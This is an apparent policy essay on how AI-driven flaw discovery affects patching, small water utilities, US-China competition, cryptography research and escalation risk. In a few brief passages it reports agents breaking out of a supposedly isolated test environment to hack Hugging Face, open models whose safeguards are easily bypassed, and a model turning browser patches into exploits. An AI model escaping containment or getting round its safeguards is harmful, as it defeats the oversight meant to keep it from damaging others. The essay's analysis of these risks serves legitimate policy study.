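In a hypothetical example, a software maker discloses a flaw and releases the fix on the same day, and attackers begin exploiting the flaw 30 days later. A utility that installs the fix after 90 days is exposed for 60 days. If AI lets the attackers begin after two days, the utility is exposed for 88 days. A bank that installs the fix within one day is not exposed in either case.

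| Time taken to install the fix | Exposure if attacks begin after 30 days | Exposure if attacks begin after 2 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day (the bank) | None | None |
| 30 days (a company with monthly updates) | None | 28 days |
| 90 days (the utility) | 60 days | 88 days |

The company with monthly updates goes from safe to exposed, even though it has not become more careless. The utility was already exposed, and its exposure grows by less than half. Switching the utility to monthly updates would once have eliminated its exposure. The switch would still cut exposure by 60 days, but 28 days would now remain.

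Real attacks have sped up much less than this. The security firm VulnCheck reports that the median time between a flaw's publication and its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026 (Garrity, 2026, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*). That change still matters for a utility on a 90-day patching schedule, which would have patched more than half of the exploited flaws before the first known attack in 2025, but less than half in early 2026. These dates record when somebody noticed an attack, so the true times are probably shorter.

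The example also overstates how safe the bank is. In the first half of 2026, attackers were using about 23% of the exploited flaws on or before the day of publication, and no patching schedule helps with those. The share was higher in 2025, at about 29%, so these figures show no sign that AI has given attackers many more zero-days.

A known flaw does not always lead to a break-in, because an attacker still has to reach the machine. A controller that nobody can reach from the internet may run safely for years despite having one.

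### What the 2026 counts show

The CVE catalogue assigns a number to each publicly recorded security flaw. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 flaws for the year by 13 November 2026. Another count stood at 97,664 the next morning. Both are about twice the 48,150 recorded in all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the increase to people searching code with AI.

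VulnCheck also says that attackers exploit only about 1.4% of flaws, but this figure is less reassuring than it sounds. The firm divides the number of flaws it newly lists as exploited in a period by the number published in that period, though many of the exploited flaws date from earlier years. The people who run Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of exploitation data, refuse to calculate this rate. They point out that more organisations can now issue CVE numbers, so the total number of published flaws would have grown even if software had stayed the same. If the share stays steady while the total grows, the number of exploited flaws still rises.

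Counts of exploited flaws are better evidence. Cisco researchers found that published flaws had risen by 105% in a year, while additions to CISA's list of exploited flaws rose by 37% (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google*). Attackers are exploiting more flaws than before, but people looking for flaws to fix have sped up far more. The flaws that AI finds also don't seem unusually dangerous. Attackers had exploited 14 (1.3%) of the 1,061 that VulnCheck could attribute to AI-assisted searches.

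Finding and publishing software flaws favours defenders who install updates promptly. A published flaw usually comes with a fix, but attackers can study the fix to learn what was wrong. Google's researchers think hackers are getting better at using AI to do this and to attack machines that lack the fix. A bank that installs the fix the day it appears is safer, but a utility that waits three months may be worse off during that time than if nobody had found the flaw.

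The totals are a poor guide to the risk to utilities in particular. A third of the flaws that VulnCheck listed as exploited in early 2026 were in the software that runs websites, and a water company can keep pumping water when its website is down. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, argues that security teams should set priorities by looking at which flaws attackers are using, which machines are exposed and what the business depends on. This leaves far fewer flaws to deal with first, though the utility needs someone to sort them. For example, attackers had exploited only one of the 1,415 flaws covered by Microsoft's October release.

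AI has also made finding flaws much faster than fixing them. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, in which selected companies used its unreleased Mythos Preview model to find and fix flaws in their own software. Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects. By 2 November it had reported 5,087 flaws to open-source maintainers, who had fixed 629, or about 12% (Anthropic, 2026). *Infosecurity Magazine* published a lower figure that month, about 4%, from VulnCheck's review of Anthropic's public ledger, which listed 217 flaws as fixed and 4,866 more as reported.

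The two counts agree closely on how many flaws Anthropic reported but disagree on how many maintainers fixed. Garrity had found a similar mismatch in September, when the ledger showed 202 fixes and Anthropic's dashboard showed 421. The ledger had received only two bulk updates by then, so it may lag behind. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier complained that almost none of the flaws had fixes and that Anthropic asked people to take its data on trust. His complaint about openness is fair, but the fix rate is low partly because maintainers received many of the reports recently. Claude also overrated the severity of some flaws, rating 91.5% of a sample as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

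Even 12% is low by earlier standards. Google's team of human security researchers says software makers met its deadline, normally 90 days, for fixing 96.9% of the flaws it reported. Murphy and Stone cited that figure in 2025 as evidence that writing fixes was not what held defenders back. That conclusion was reasonable then, but hundreds of reports will overwhelm a handful of volunteers who could deal with one careful report a month. Anthropic says that human checking limits how many flaws it can disclose.

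Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gave a more hopeful assessment on 24 November. It said attacks by people using AI agents had risen markedly since September, but that they were not novel and good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen. The centre said this a week before AISI reported that models could break into its best-protected test network, and it can only judge attacks that somebody detected. Its assessment is still the best evidence that a well-run organisation can withstand such attacks, but few organisations follow the advice. In a British government survey that Murphy and Stone cite, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 40% used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password.

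### Slow updates and small water systems

Plants patch late partly for good reasons. An update needs testing and a planned shutdown, and a faulty one could disrupt service as an attack would. CISA now tells federal agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws within three days. If a treatment plant followed such a rule for its controllers, patching might interrupt service more often than hackers would.

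Plants may also have to wait for their suppliers to provide fixes. In 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in a widely used piece of encryption software. The fix was simple, and operators of ordinary web servers could install it quickly. Owners of industrial control systems that contained the same software had to wait while the manufacturer adopted the fix, rebuilt the device's software, tested it and sent it out. According to Murphy and Stone, this took weeks, and it never happened where the manufacturer had gone out of business. OT equipment stays in service so long that some of it will still be in use after its manufacturer has closed.

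AI could shorten some of these steps. A manufacturer could use it to write and test fixes, and a utility could use it to find which of its machines contain a flawed component. But AI cannot supply the spare pump a plant needs to keep running while engineers update the main one. If an update has to wait, operators can block outside connections to the equipment and monitor it more closely.

Small water systems often lack the people to do even this. Texas has more than 7,400 public water systems for 31 million people, according to Texas Cyber Command's *Texas to lead “Project Watershed 250” cybersecurity pilot*. That averages about 4,200 people per system, but the typical system is much smaller because a few big cities account for millions of customers. A utility of that size may have a few operators and no security specialist. US intelligence officials have warned that far too many water utilities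 have outdated software, poor password practices and control systems exposed to the open internet, according to the Cyber Readiness Institute's *Water Utilities Need Cyber Support*.

Town water utilities find it hard to justify spending more on security. A town that pays for it must raise water bills or put off pipe repairs, and in most years it would see no difference. An attack would also harm others, such as a hospital that loses its water supply, so a utility that considers only its own losses will spend too little.

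In March 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a rule telling states to assess cybersecurity during regular inspections of water systems. Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa challenged the rule in court, with support from water industry associations, and the agency withdrew it that October. The opponents argued that the EPA had exceeded its authority and that small systems would bear heavy costs. The cost objection had some force, because inspections can find problems such as weak passwords but don't fund staff to run the network afterwards. But the withdrawal left most small systems without a federal inspection requirement for cybersecurity.

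### Defensive programmes and their results

The Trump administration has chosen voluntary help instead. On 31 August 2026 it announced Project Watershed 250, a six-month trial that offers Texas water utilities free services from companies including Microsoft, Google and Dragos, which specialises in industrial security. Utilities that join get an assessment of their weaknesses, practical help fixing them and some AI tools. CyberScoop's *‘Watershed 250’ test program in Texas looks to private sector* contrasts this approach with the EPA's audit requirements. The trial helps only utilities that sign up, whereas the EPA's rule would have covered every system but offered little help with repairs.

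Sabin (2026), in *Trump administration tests cyber and AI tools to secure Texas water systems*, reports that the White House had been planning the Texas trial for months. It began while at least 12 states were responding to attacks on water systems that officials suspected Iran of carrying out. The trial runs until about the end of February 2027 and has no published results yet. Even a successful trial would be hard to repeat nationwide if it depended on a dozen companies donating their time. Nicole Tisdale, a witness at a 2026 House hearing on water security, compared federal warnings to a fire alarm and said the government also has to send the fire truck.

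The clearest results come from a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which planted flaws in 54 million lines of code and had teams build AI systems to find and repair them without human help. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the systems found 77% of the planted flaws and patched 61%. They repaired about four-fifths of what they found, a far better rate than the maintainers in Anthropic's records have achieved. The competition showed that AI can write fixes in large numbers, but it did not test whether anyone would install them, since no volunteer had to read and accept a patch and no plant had to shut down to install one.

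Project Glasswing has had its best results at large companies. In May, Anthropic said that Palo Alto Networks' latest release contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. At one partner bank, Anthropic's model helped staff detect and stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. Anthropic chose these examples to show its product at work, but the surge in patches from the software makers is public and easy to check. Small utilities that use those companies' products also benefit once they install the updates.

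AI can also help defenders notice an intruder. Attackers usually need several steps to get from a first login to anything valuable, and each step is a chance to catch them. Traffic on a plant's control network tends to be repetitive, which should make unusual commands easier to spot than on an office network. Murphy and Stone expect defenders to eventually gain a decisive advantage in detection, but they warn that every organisation will have to adapt the tools to its own network and pay to run them. Utilities also need staff on call to respond to alarms at night, or the tools will be of little use then.

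Attackers and defenders may be fairly evenly matched when both have AI. In *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), researchers had AI agents attack and defend live systems, and found no significant difference between attackers and defenders when the defenders had to keep their services running. This finding offers little reassurance for a utility that has no AI agent defending it.

China's efforts are harder to judge because State Grid, the state-owned company that supplies electricity to more than a billion people, has tried out AI for defence, but there are no public results comparable with DARPA's. The company's structure may help it more than any AI model, because its managers can order the same change across most of the country, whereas officials in Washington have to persuade thousands of separate utilities. But a flaw in equipment that State Grid uses everywhere could affect most of the national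 grid.

### A bank, a grid operator and a small water utility

For now, AI probably helps a large bank more than it helps the bank's attackers. The bank can pay for good models and for people to act on what the models find, it can install most updates within days, and it benefits whenever a big software company fixes its products. It is still vulnerable to flaws that attackers exploit before a fix exists, to suppliers with weak security, and to outages caused by updates it installs too hastily.

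A large grid operator can defend its office systems almost as well as a bank does, but its control systems change slowly even when it follows the rules. Under American standards, large operators have 35 days to assess a new security patch for their more important systems, and another 35 to install it or plan another way to reduce the risk. If attacks began after two days, as in the illustrative example, an operator that used all that time would be exposed for 68 days.

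A grid operator has engineers who know the equipment, staff on duty at all hours and ways to reroute power. An attacker who wants a long blackout faces the costs that Slayton described, which AI has not removed. An attacker who only wants to get in and wait, as Volt Typhoon is accused of doing, needs much less knowledge of the equipment. AI therefore seems to increase the risk of pre-positioning more than the risk of lasting damage for grid operators.

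AI helps attackers most against small water utilities. These utilities were protected mainly because few capable hackers had a reason to attack them, but automated attacks take so little effort that attackers need hardly any reason. Better defensive tools will reach small utilities last, if they have anyone to install them. The measures that would help them most are old and cheap: taking controllers off the open internet, replacing default passwords, and making sure staff can still run the pumps by hand. These measures don't depend on AI or on a manufacturer's next patch, but someone has to spend a few days on them.

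Most of these utilities serve so few people that if one failed, the problem would be local. But a utility that supplies a port or an air base could matter in a war over Taiwan, and it may have no more security staff than the others.

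## Why both governments want the most capable models

A government would want the best available AI model to search for flaws in the software of a utility that supplies water to an air base, whether it wanted to protect that supply or be able to cut it off.

### One skill with two uses

A model that looks for flaws reads a program's code, guesses where the program might misbehave, and tests the guess. A successful test is proof of a flaw, which a software maker can use to write a fix and an intruder can use to break in. A country therefore cannot train a model to find flaws for defenders without also making one that could find them for attackers. Safeguards may make the model refuse some requests, but anyone who gets past them or steals the model can still use it to find flaws.

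OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies also warned about AI-enabled attacks in an open letter on 27 August 2026. They wrote that "we have a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses," according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the signatories expected attacks to become more numerous and more complicated as companies kept building models that can both attack and defend.

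The government that first has a stronger model can find software flaws that nobody else knows about. It can have a flaw fixed, which protects everyone who uses the software, including its rival. It can also keep the flaw secret and use it for spying or pre-positioning. The advantage ends when the rival finds the same flaw with a comparable model, or when someone fixes it.

Both governments already have ways to learn about flaws early. American agencies decide among themselves whether to disclose the flaws they find or keep them. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required companies to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours, and American researchers have found that the Ministry of State Security can access those reports.

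### The choice as a game

A simple game shows why this leads to a security dilemma. Each government chooses either to restrain itself or build stronger models for cyber operations. In the table, the first number is the United States' payoff and the second is China's. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

| | China restrains | China builds |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
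| **United States builds** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

In a simple game, the United States and China each choose whether to build the most capable AI models or hold back, and each scores the four possible outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). If China holds back, the United States gets 4 by building and 3 by holding back. If China builds, the United States gets 2 by building and 1 by holding back. Building is better for the United States in both cases, and the same is true for China. Both therefore build and get 2 each, although both would get 3 if they both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't solve it, because a government certain of its rival's restraint would still do better by building.

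Now suppose joint restraint is worth 4 to each side and building alone is worth only 3, perhaps because a government that builds alone still risks accidents and theft. Each government now does best by restraining if the other restrains, but still does best by building if the other builds. This version is called a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag together but are each tempted to go after a hare.

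Restraint in the second game depends on how likely each side thinks the other is to restrain. If the United States puts that probability at p, its expected payoffs are:

Restrain: 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p

Build: 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p

A government does better by restraining itself when p, its estimate of the probability that the other will do the same, is above one half. If restraining itself alone were worth 0 instead of 1, p would have to be above two thirds. Verification helps by giving each side a reason to raise its estimate.

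It can also help in the first game if the two governments face the same choice every year. A government that cheats gains one point a year until its rival responds by building, then loses one point every year after that. If the rival takes five years to notice, the cheating government gains five points before it loses any.

Verification is hard because the same skills let a model repair software or break into it. Inspectors can count missiles, but a model is a file, and one trained for repairs looks much like one meant for attack. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the security dilemma is worst when attack has the advantage and preparations for it look the same as preparations for defence. Chinese officials who have read about the Pentagon's interest in AI tools for use against China's power grid have little reason to assume that an American model is only for repairs.

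The game also leaves out the AI companies, which want better models mainly to sell them. A model that gets better at programming usually gets better at hacking too. To restrain itself, a government might therefore have to slow down a large part of its AI industry, which makes unilateral restraint even less attractive than it appears in the table.

### How large the lead is

Public estimates do not directly measure the American lead over China in cyber capability. The closest substitute is the gap between the best closed models, which are American, and the best open-weight models, which are Chinese. *Open-weight models*, from the research group Epoch AI, gives an estimate from 16 October 2026 that puts this gap at six to seven months in cybersecurity. The leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months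 earlier.

Other estimates are close to Epoch's. In the summer, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Lyptus Research had estimated about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder. The groups used different tests, so Epoch's higher figure does not mean the gap grew again in the autumn.

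The true gap may be larger. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones, which developers cannot prepare for, and found that public tests may understate the general gap by almost half. The private tests could overstate the gap, because some testers run Chinese models through outside providers that may make them perform worse.

AISI estimated in February that the length of the hacking tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, the leading model can complete tasks about 2.4 to 2.8 times as long as a model six or seven months behind can.

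The gap also varies widely between tasks, which a single figure in months doesn't show. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes British and American government tests of Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July. K3 completed a simulated attack on a weakly defended company network in one of 10 attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven. On a harder test using 41 recent flaws in a web browser's engine, the best closed models gained full control in an average of 20 cases and K3 in none. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have seen a smaller gap.

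The gap between American and Chinese models is a better guide to which country can build a capable model than to which can use one. The hackers in the 2025 campaign that Anthropic attributed to China used Claude, an American model. Laboratories in both countries may also have stronger models than they have released.

The lead gives defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers can download a model that finds them too. A utility that installs updates every 90 days could complete two full rounds of updates in seven months. But someone has to write the fixes first, and by early November open-source maintainers had fixed only about 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

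Defenders also lose time if they have to wait for access. Suppose selected companies get a model in January, everyone else gets it in April, and an open-weight equivalent appears in August. The selected companies have seven months to prepare, and a small utility has four. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reported AISI's warning that defenders have less time as the gap between frontier and open models shrinks, because open models are cheap to run and their safeguards are easy to bypass.

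For some attacks, a model that trails by half a year is good enough. Epoch found in late October that a version of GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A faster update might have protected those users, but a better American model would not have.

### Holding back the strongest models

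AI companies try to give defenders a head start through staged release, in which a small group gets a model's strongest abilities before the public does. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview in April 2026. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that on 1 September OpenAI said its Astra model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI said it would at first limit the most powerful cyber capabilities to trusted testers.

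Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that free models had come so close to the frontier that such restrictions hardly mattered. This seems right for attacks on badly protected networks, but it goes too far for well-protected software, where K3 fell well short of the closed models a month later. Staged release therefore gives software makers the most time to repair products that millions of people run. It helps a town's water utility less, since the utility is unlikely to be among the trusted testers.

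The US government also sees some models before the public does. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than people realised, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several.

### Chips, licences and distillation

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China. Laboratories need chips to train models, and militaries and hacking contractors need them to run many agents at once. The controls have probably slowed Chinese laboratories, but after four years of restrictions those laboratories are only a few months behind American ones.

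American export policy has been inconsistent. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that extended export controls to the parameters of the most advanced closed models, and the Trump administration rescinded it that May. Trump later decided to let China buy more powerful chips. Supporters argue that such sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Just Security objected that the decision would let China produce "more unsafe models, and faster".

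On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign person used its Mythos or Fable models, even a foreigner working in the United States. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Users abroad regained access to the more widely used model on 1 July, with tighter safeguards. Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses and government users in allied countries lost the models without warning. Fear of attackers prompted the order, which also cut off people using the models for defence.

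The next dispute was over distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model a large number of questions and trains another model on the answers. This can be much cheaper than developing the same abilities independently. Distillation is common in the industry and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. Chinese officials had already answered the charge in talks in July, reportedly by defending distillation as a standard technique. In November, Reuters cited one unnamed US official as saying that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese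 developers told Reuters it was one factor among several.

Both positions could be partly right. Many developers use distillation, but distilling one's own models is different from distilling a supplier's on a huge scale against its terms. Distillation is also more useful for catching up than for taking the lead, because a developer has to wait for someone else's model before copying its answers. If Washington is right about how much distillation matters, stopping it would widen the gap more than another round of chip controls. That would be difficult, though, because the questions can look like those of ordinary customers.

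### The dispute over AI and cryptography

Cryptography protects payments, passwords and software updates. Much of it relies on mathematical problems that are very hard to solve without a secret key. A software flaw usually affects one program, and the program's maker can fix it. But if one of these problems is easier to solve than people thought, everyone whose cryptography relies on it has to switch to another method. For a utility, this could mean replacing controllers that it expected to keep for another decade.

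In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* described how researchers had used Mythos Preview to improve known attacks on two algorithms. The improved attacks did not endanger any system in use. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google later told the US government that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. VandeHei reported that the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

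On 2 December the NSA urged operators of sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods meant to withstand quantum computers. The price of bitcoin fell sharply. Adam Segal pointed out in *What the NSA's Post-Quantum Encryption Warning Really Means* that a joint government statement had said the discoveries were not an "immediate and widespread threat".

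Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, according to the sources for a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. The sources said the NSA was considering further rules, which might require people in the industry to have security clearances for sensitive work, make companies limit what customers could do, and let the agency see any significant finding first. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be binding.

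In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They did not mention a pause, and they defended the research by saying that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They added that "American labs are not the only research labs". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sounded more willing to defer to the government when he said on a podcast the next day that the government was right to decide how companies do this work and who sees the results.

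The main objection to a pause is that nobody can assume mathematics will stay within one country or a few laboratories. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026) made this argument in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, which supports care in disclosing discoveries but opposes slowing discovery itself. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but many people without that interest agree. Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, reported that both independent experts and industry thought controls would harm national security. The headline of Constantin (2026), *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, quoted the blunter objection that there is "No way to maintain a monopoly over math".

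Chinese models can also do useful work in cryptography. They helped find 63 weaknesses, 25 of them critical, in proposed Chinese encryption standards, according to a report from universities in Finland and China described in AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026). These were among 556 findings, and the targets were experimental designs that nobody had yet relied on. Finding faults in a new proposal is much easier than weakening a method that mathematicians have studied for decades, so the report does not show that Chinese models are close to matching what the American laboratories found.

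A pause could still help if it delayed the theft of a discovery by a year while banks and utilities replaced their encryption, but it would also leave Americans knowing less about which systems to replace first. The first-look proposal also creates a conflict of interest, because the NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them. If it has stored a rival's encrypted messages, it has a reason to keep a new weakness secret. Chinese officials could reasonably suspect it of doing so, just as Americans suspect China's Ministry of State Security of using the flaws that Chinese companies must report.

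US export controls on encryption are a discouraging precedent. In the 1990s the government classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export, but the knowledge spread anyway through academic papers and free software. The government had dropped most of the controls by 2000.

### Whether a lead makes either country safer

One argument for preserving an American lead is that someone will find these weaknesses first. The American laboratories promptly reported what they found to their government, which warned the public in December. Americans have no assurance that a Chinese laboratory would have done the same. A company that runs a closed model can also watch for misuse, which is how Anthropic caught the 2025 campaign.

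This argument is strongest when the country with the more capable models uses them to fix vulnerabilities. Knowing about a secret flaw in Chinese software does not protect an American water utility, and if both countries use the same software, keeping the flaw secret leaves the utility exposed too.

Racing also creates risks for both countries. Just Security says the Trump administration has tried to reduce safety requirements to keep America's competitive advantage. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI had reduced their safeguards and wrongly believed that the test environment was isolated. Woodward and Rogoyski blame people for failing to contain the models properly and reject the idea that the models went rogue. Laboratories in either country are more likely to make such mistakes when they hurry. Just Security argues that both governments have an interest in keeping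 criminals and terrorists from using their companies' models, which is a reason to think the second game describes their situation better than the first.

Trying to keep a lead can also encourage rivals to build their own alternatives. The United States used to degrade the civilian signal of its GPS satellites and kept the ability to deny access to it in a crisis. China built its own system, BeiDou, and even American allies in Europe built Galileo. Woodward and Rogoyski expect controls on AI models to have a similar effect.

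Chinese leaders have said for years that China cannot rely on foreign technology. Xi Jinping told scientists in 2018 that a country cannot get core technologies by asking, buying or begging. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. The Foreign Ministry regularly accuses Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security". In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies.

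These statements serve China's interests, as American warnings about distillation serve America's. They also point to the American lead, which the table leaves out. An agreement to stop now would freeze that lead, so Beijing might value joint restraint less than Washington does, even if it feared the next generation of models just as much.

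## How one incident could lead to a wider conflict

A blackout or a newly discovered intruder leads to war only if a government decides to respond with force, which has been rare. According to the Cato Institute, cyberattacks from 2000 to 2016 did not generally lead to further attacks. But the United States and China have not faced each other in a military crisis since both built cyber forces in the mid-2000s, so the record is weak evidence of how they would behave in one. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) argues that the effect of cyber capabilities depends on the political situation in which states use them.

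In a crisis over Taiwan, an incident could spread in at least five ways. China could deliberately disrupt American infrastructure to delay US forces. Either government could mistake spying for preparation to attack, blame the wrong country, cause more damage than it meant to, or strike early because it expected to lose its access to the other's networks.

### What each government has said about using force

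American officials have said they might answer a cyberattack with military force, but they have not said how severe the attack would have to be. In 2021 President Joe Biden said that if the United States ended up in "a real shooting war" with a major power, a cyber breach would be the cause. In *Tripwire for Real War?*, Bajak (2022) called the rules for responding to such a breach fuzzy.

The Trump administration has been more threatening but no more precise. "We will not confine our responses to the 'cyber' realm," it wrote in *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (White House, 2026). Analysts at RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, thought this could include military action. Later in March, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said adversaries would not hold American infrastructure at risk by physical means because they know the response would be "rather dramatic". He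 wanted them to think the same way about cyberspace, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *U.S. Cyber Strategy Aims to Reset Adversaries’ Risk Calculus Amid Iran Threats* (2026). The comparison is imperfect because China's nuclear missiles already hold American cities at risk, and Washington does not respond with force.

The most specific American guidance dates from 2012, when Harold Koh, then the State Department's legal adviser, said a cyber operation would probably count as a use of force if it directly caused death, injury or significant destruction. One of his examples was opening a dam above a populated area. An hour-long blackout that hurt nobody would probably not meet this standard, but a week-long blackout in which hospital patients died might.

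China has not published a threshold either. Its 2021 position, reproduced in CCDCOE's *National position of the People's Republic of China (2021)*, accepts that the UN Charter's ban on force applies in cyberspace. It treats a break-in that disrupts or damages another state's infrastructure as a violation of sovereignty, but urges states to apply the law on going to war "with prudence". According to EU Cyber Direct, a European research project, China also maintains that the law of self-defence remains unclear in cyberspace without an international consensus. In *How China's Views on the Law of Jus ad Bellum...*, which is about cyberwarfare, Ku finds a sharp divide between the American and Chinese legal positions.

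Vague thresholds let leaders choose not to retaliate without appearing to break a promise, but they also make it easier for a rival to misjudge the response to an attack. *The Cyber Gap*, a September 2026 Council on Foreign Relations report by Ferren, Segal and Doshi, concludes that American deterrence efforts have not changed China's behaviour. Chinese planners who agree might expect a weaker response than they would get.

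### Deliberate disruption to delay American forces

If Beijing decided to blockade or invade Taiwan, it might use its access to cut power or water around the ports and bases that American forces need. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* quotes a 2013 Chinese military textbook that described how the military could "infiltrate, attack, and paralyze" an enemy's important civilian networks. Brandon Pugh, the US Army's principal cyber adviser, has asked whether the Army could still move people and equipment if the infrastructure supplying its bases failed.

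Beijing would find an attack hard to time. Attacking before Washington had decided whether to fight might push it into fighting, but an attack after American ships had left port would delay them less. Beijing might instead cause a small outage as a warning. Segal, in *China’s Cyber Crisis Management*, expects that China may use disruptive attacks to signal or coerce, but warns that such signals are hard to read and could provoke a military response.

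The US government would have to decide whether the outage was a warning or the start of a war. Members of Congress practised this kind of decision in a July 2026 war game, weighing responses to simulated Chinese attacks on infrastructure (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*).

Past wars give Beijing reason to doubt that the plan would work. *The End of the Gray Zone?* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026) finds that cyberattacks have helped on the battlefield only when the attacker was far stronger. Caracas briefly lost power as American forces entered Venezuela, for example, but Russia's cyberattacks at the start of its 2022 invasion of Ukraine had limited effects, and Ukraine recovered quickly.

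Bahrami and colleagues think AI could let attackers strike again faster than victims can recover. Suppose a port's utility needs two days to restore service. One attack a month would leave the port without service for two days a month, while an attack every three days would leave it without service two-thirds of the time. Their claim is a forecast, and several of them work for companies that sell AI security products or build offensive AI. Defenders would also learn from each attack, which should make the next one harder.

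Backup generators, manual controls and alternative ports would reduce the delay. They would also make the attack less tempting, because Beijing would be risking war with the United States to gain perhaps a few hours.

### Espionage mistaken for preparation to attack

Investigators search harder during a crisis, so they are more likely to find intruders. But they have far less time to judge an intruder's purpose than American agencies had with Volt Typhoon.

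In *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield*, Buchanan and Cunningham give four reasons why leaders who discover an intrusion during a crisis might assume the worst and use force. Waiting could put their military at a disadvantage. The crisis may already have convinced them that the rival is hostile. Anger at the discovery could make them more willing to take risks. And an intrusion that their specialists regard as routine may alarm senior officials, especially if those specialists are not present to advise them.

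Leaders might also hold back, as they usually have, if they think the possible attack would do little harm or the dispute is not worth a war. After Russian hackers got into unclassified American networks in 1998 and 1999, the deputy secretary of defense, John Hamre, told Congress that the country was "in the middle of a cyber war". The government responded by hacking back to learn more. But its officials had time to investigate, which they might not have during a blockade.

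Chinese military writers understand that spying and attack are similar. A 2013 book from China's Academy of Military Science noted that an operator could switch from one to the other by pressing a key, but it rated the chance that reconnaissance would start a crisis or war as "not high". Buchanan and Cunningham found no evidence that China had studied this danger carefully, though their sources were old and Chinese thinking may have changed. They thought the United States had studied the danger and become confident that it could manage it. Each government might therefore keep spying during a crisis without expecting the other to misread it.

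AI could make a misreading more likely by helping defenders find many intrusions at once. If defenders used new AI tools to search hundreds of networks in the same week, they might find 20 intruders, some of whom had been there for years. Officials could mistake these discoveries for a sudden Chinese offensive.

AI could also help investigators work out what an intruder's software does. But the nuclear policy scholar James Acton points out in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (2020) that proving a program can only spy does not rule out an attack, because the intruder could bring in a different program through the same opening.

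A government can reduce the risk before a crisis by limiting its own spying on the most sensitive networks. Acton recommends that people who understand how foreign leaders think should review risky operations, since the officers who propose them have no special training in predicting a rival's reaction. President Obama required presidential approval for any cyber operation, including spying, that was likely to have significant consequences. In 2018 President Trump gave military commanders more freedom, which made operations faster but removed some of those checks.

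### Blame placed on the wrong country

Officials have to establish that an attack caused an outage before they can blame anyone for it. Whittaker (2026) writes in *Outages keep piling up. Or are we just noticing them more?* that people usually ask first whether a big outage was a cyberattack, and that the answer is almost always no.

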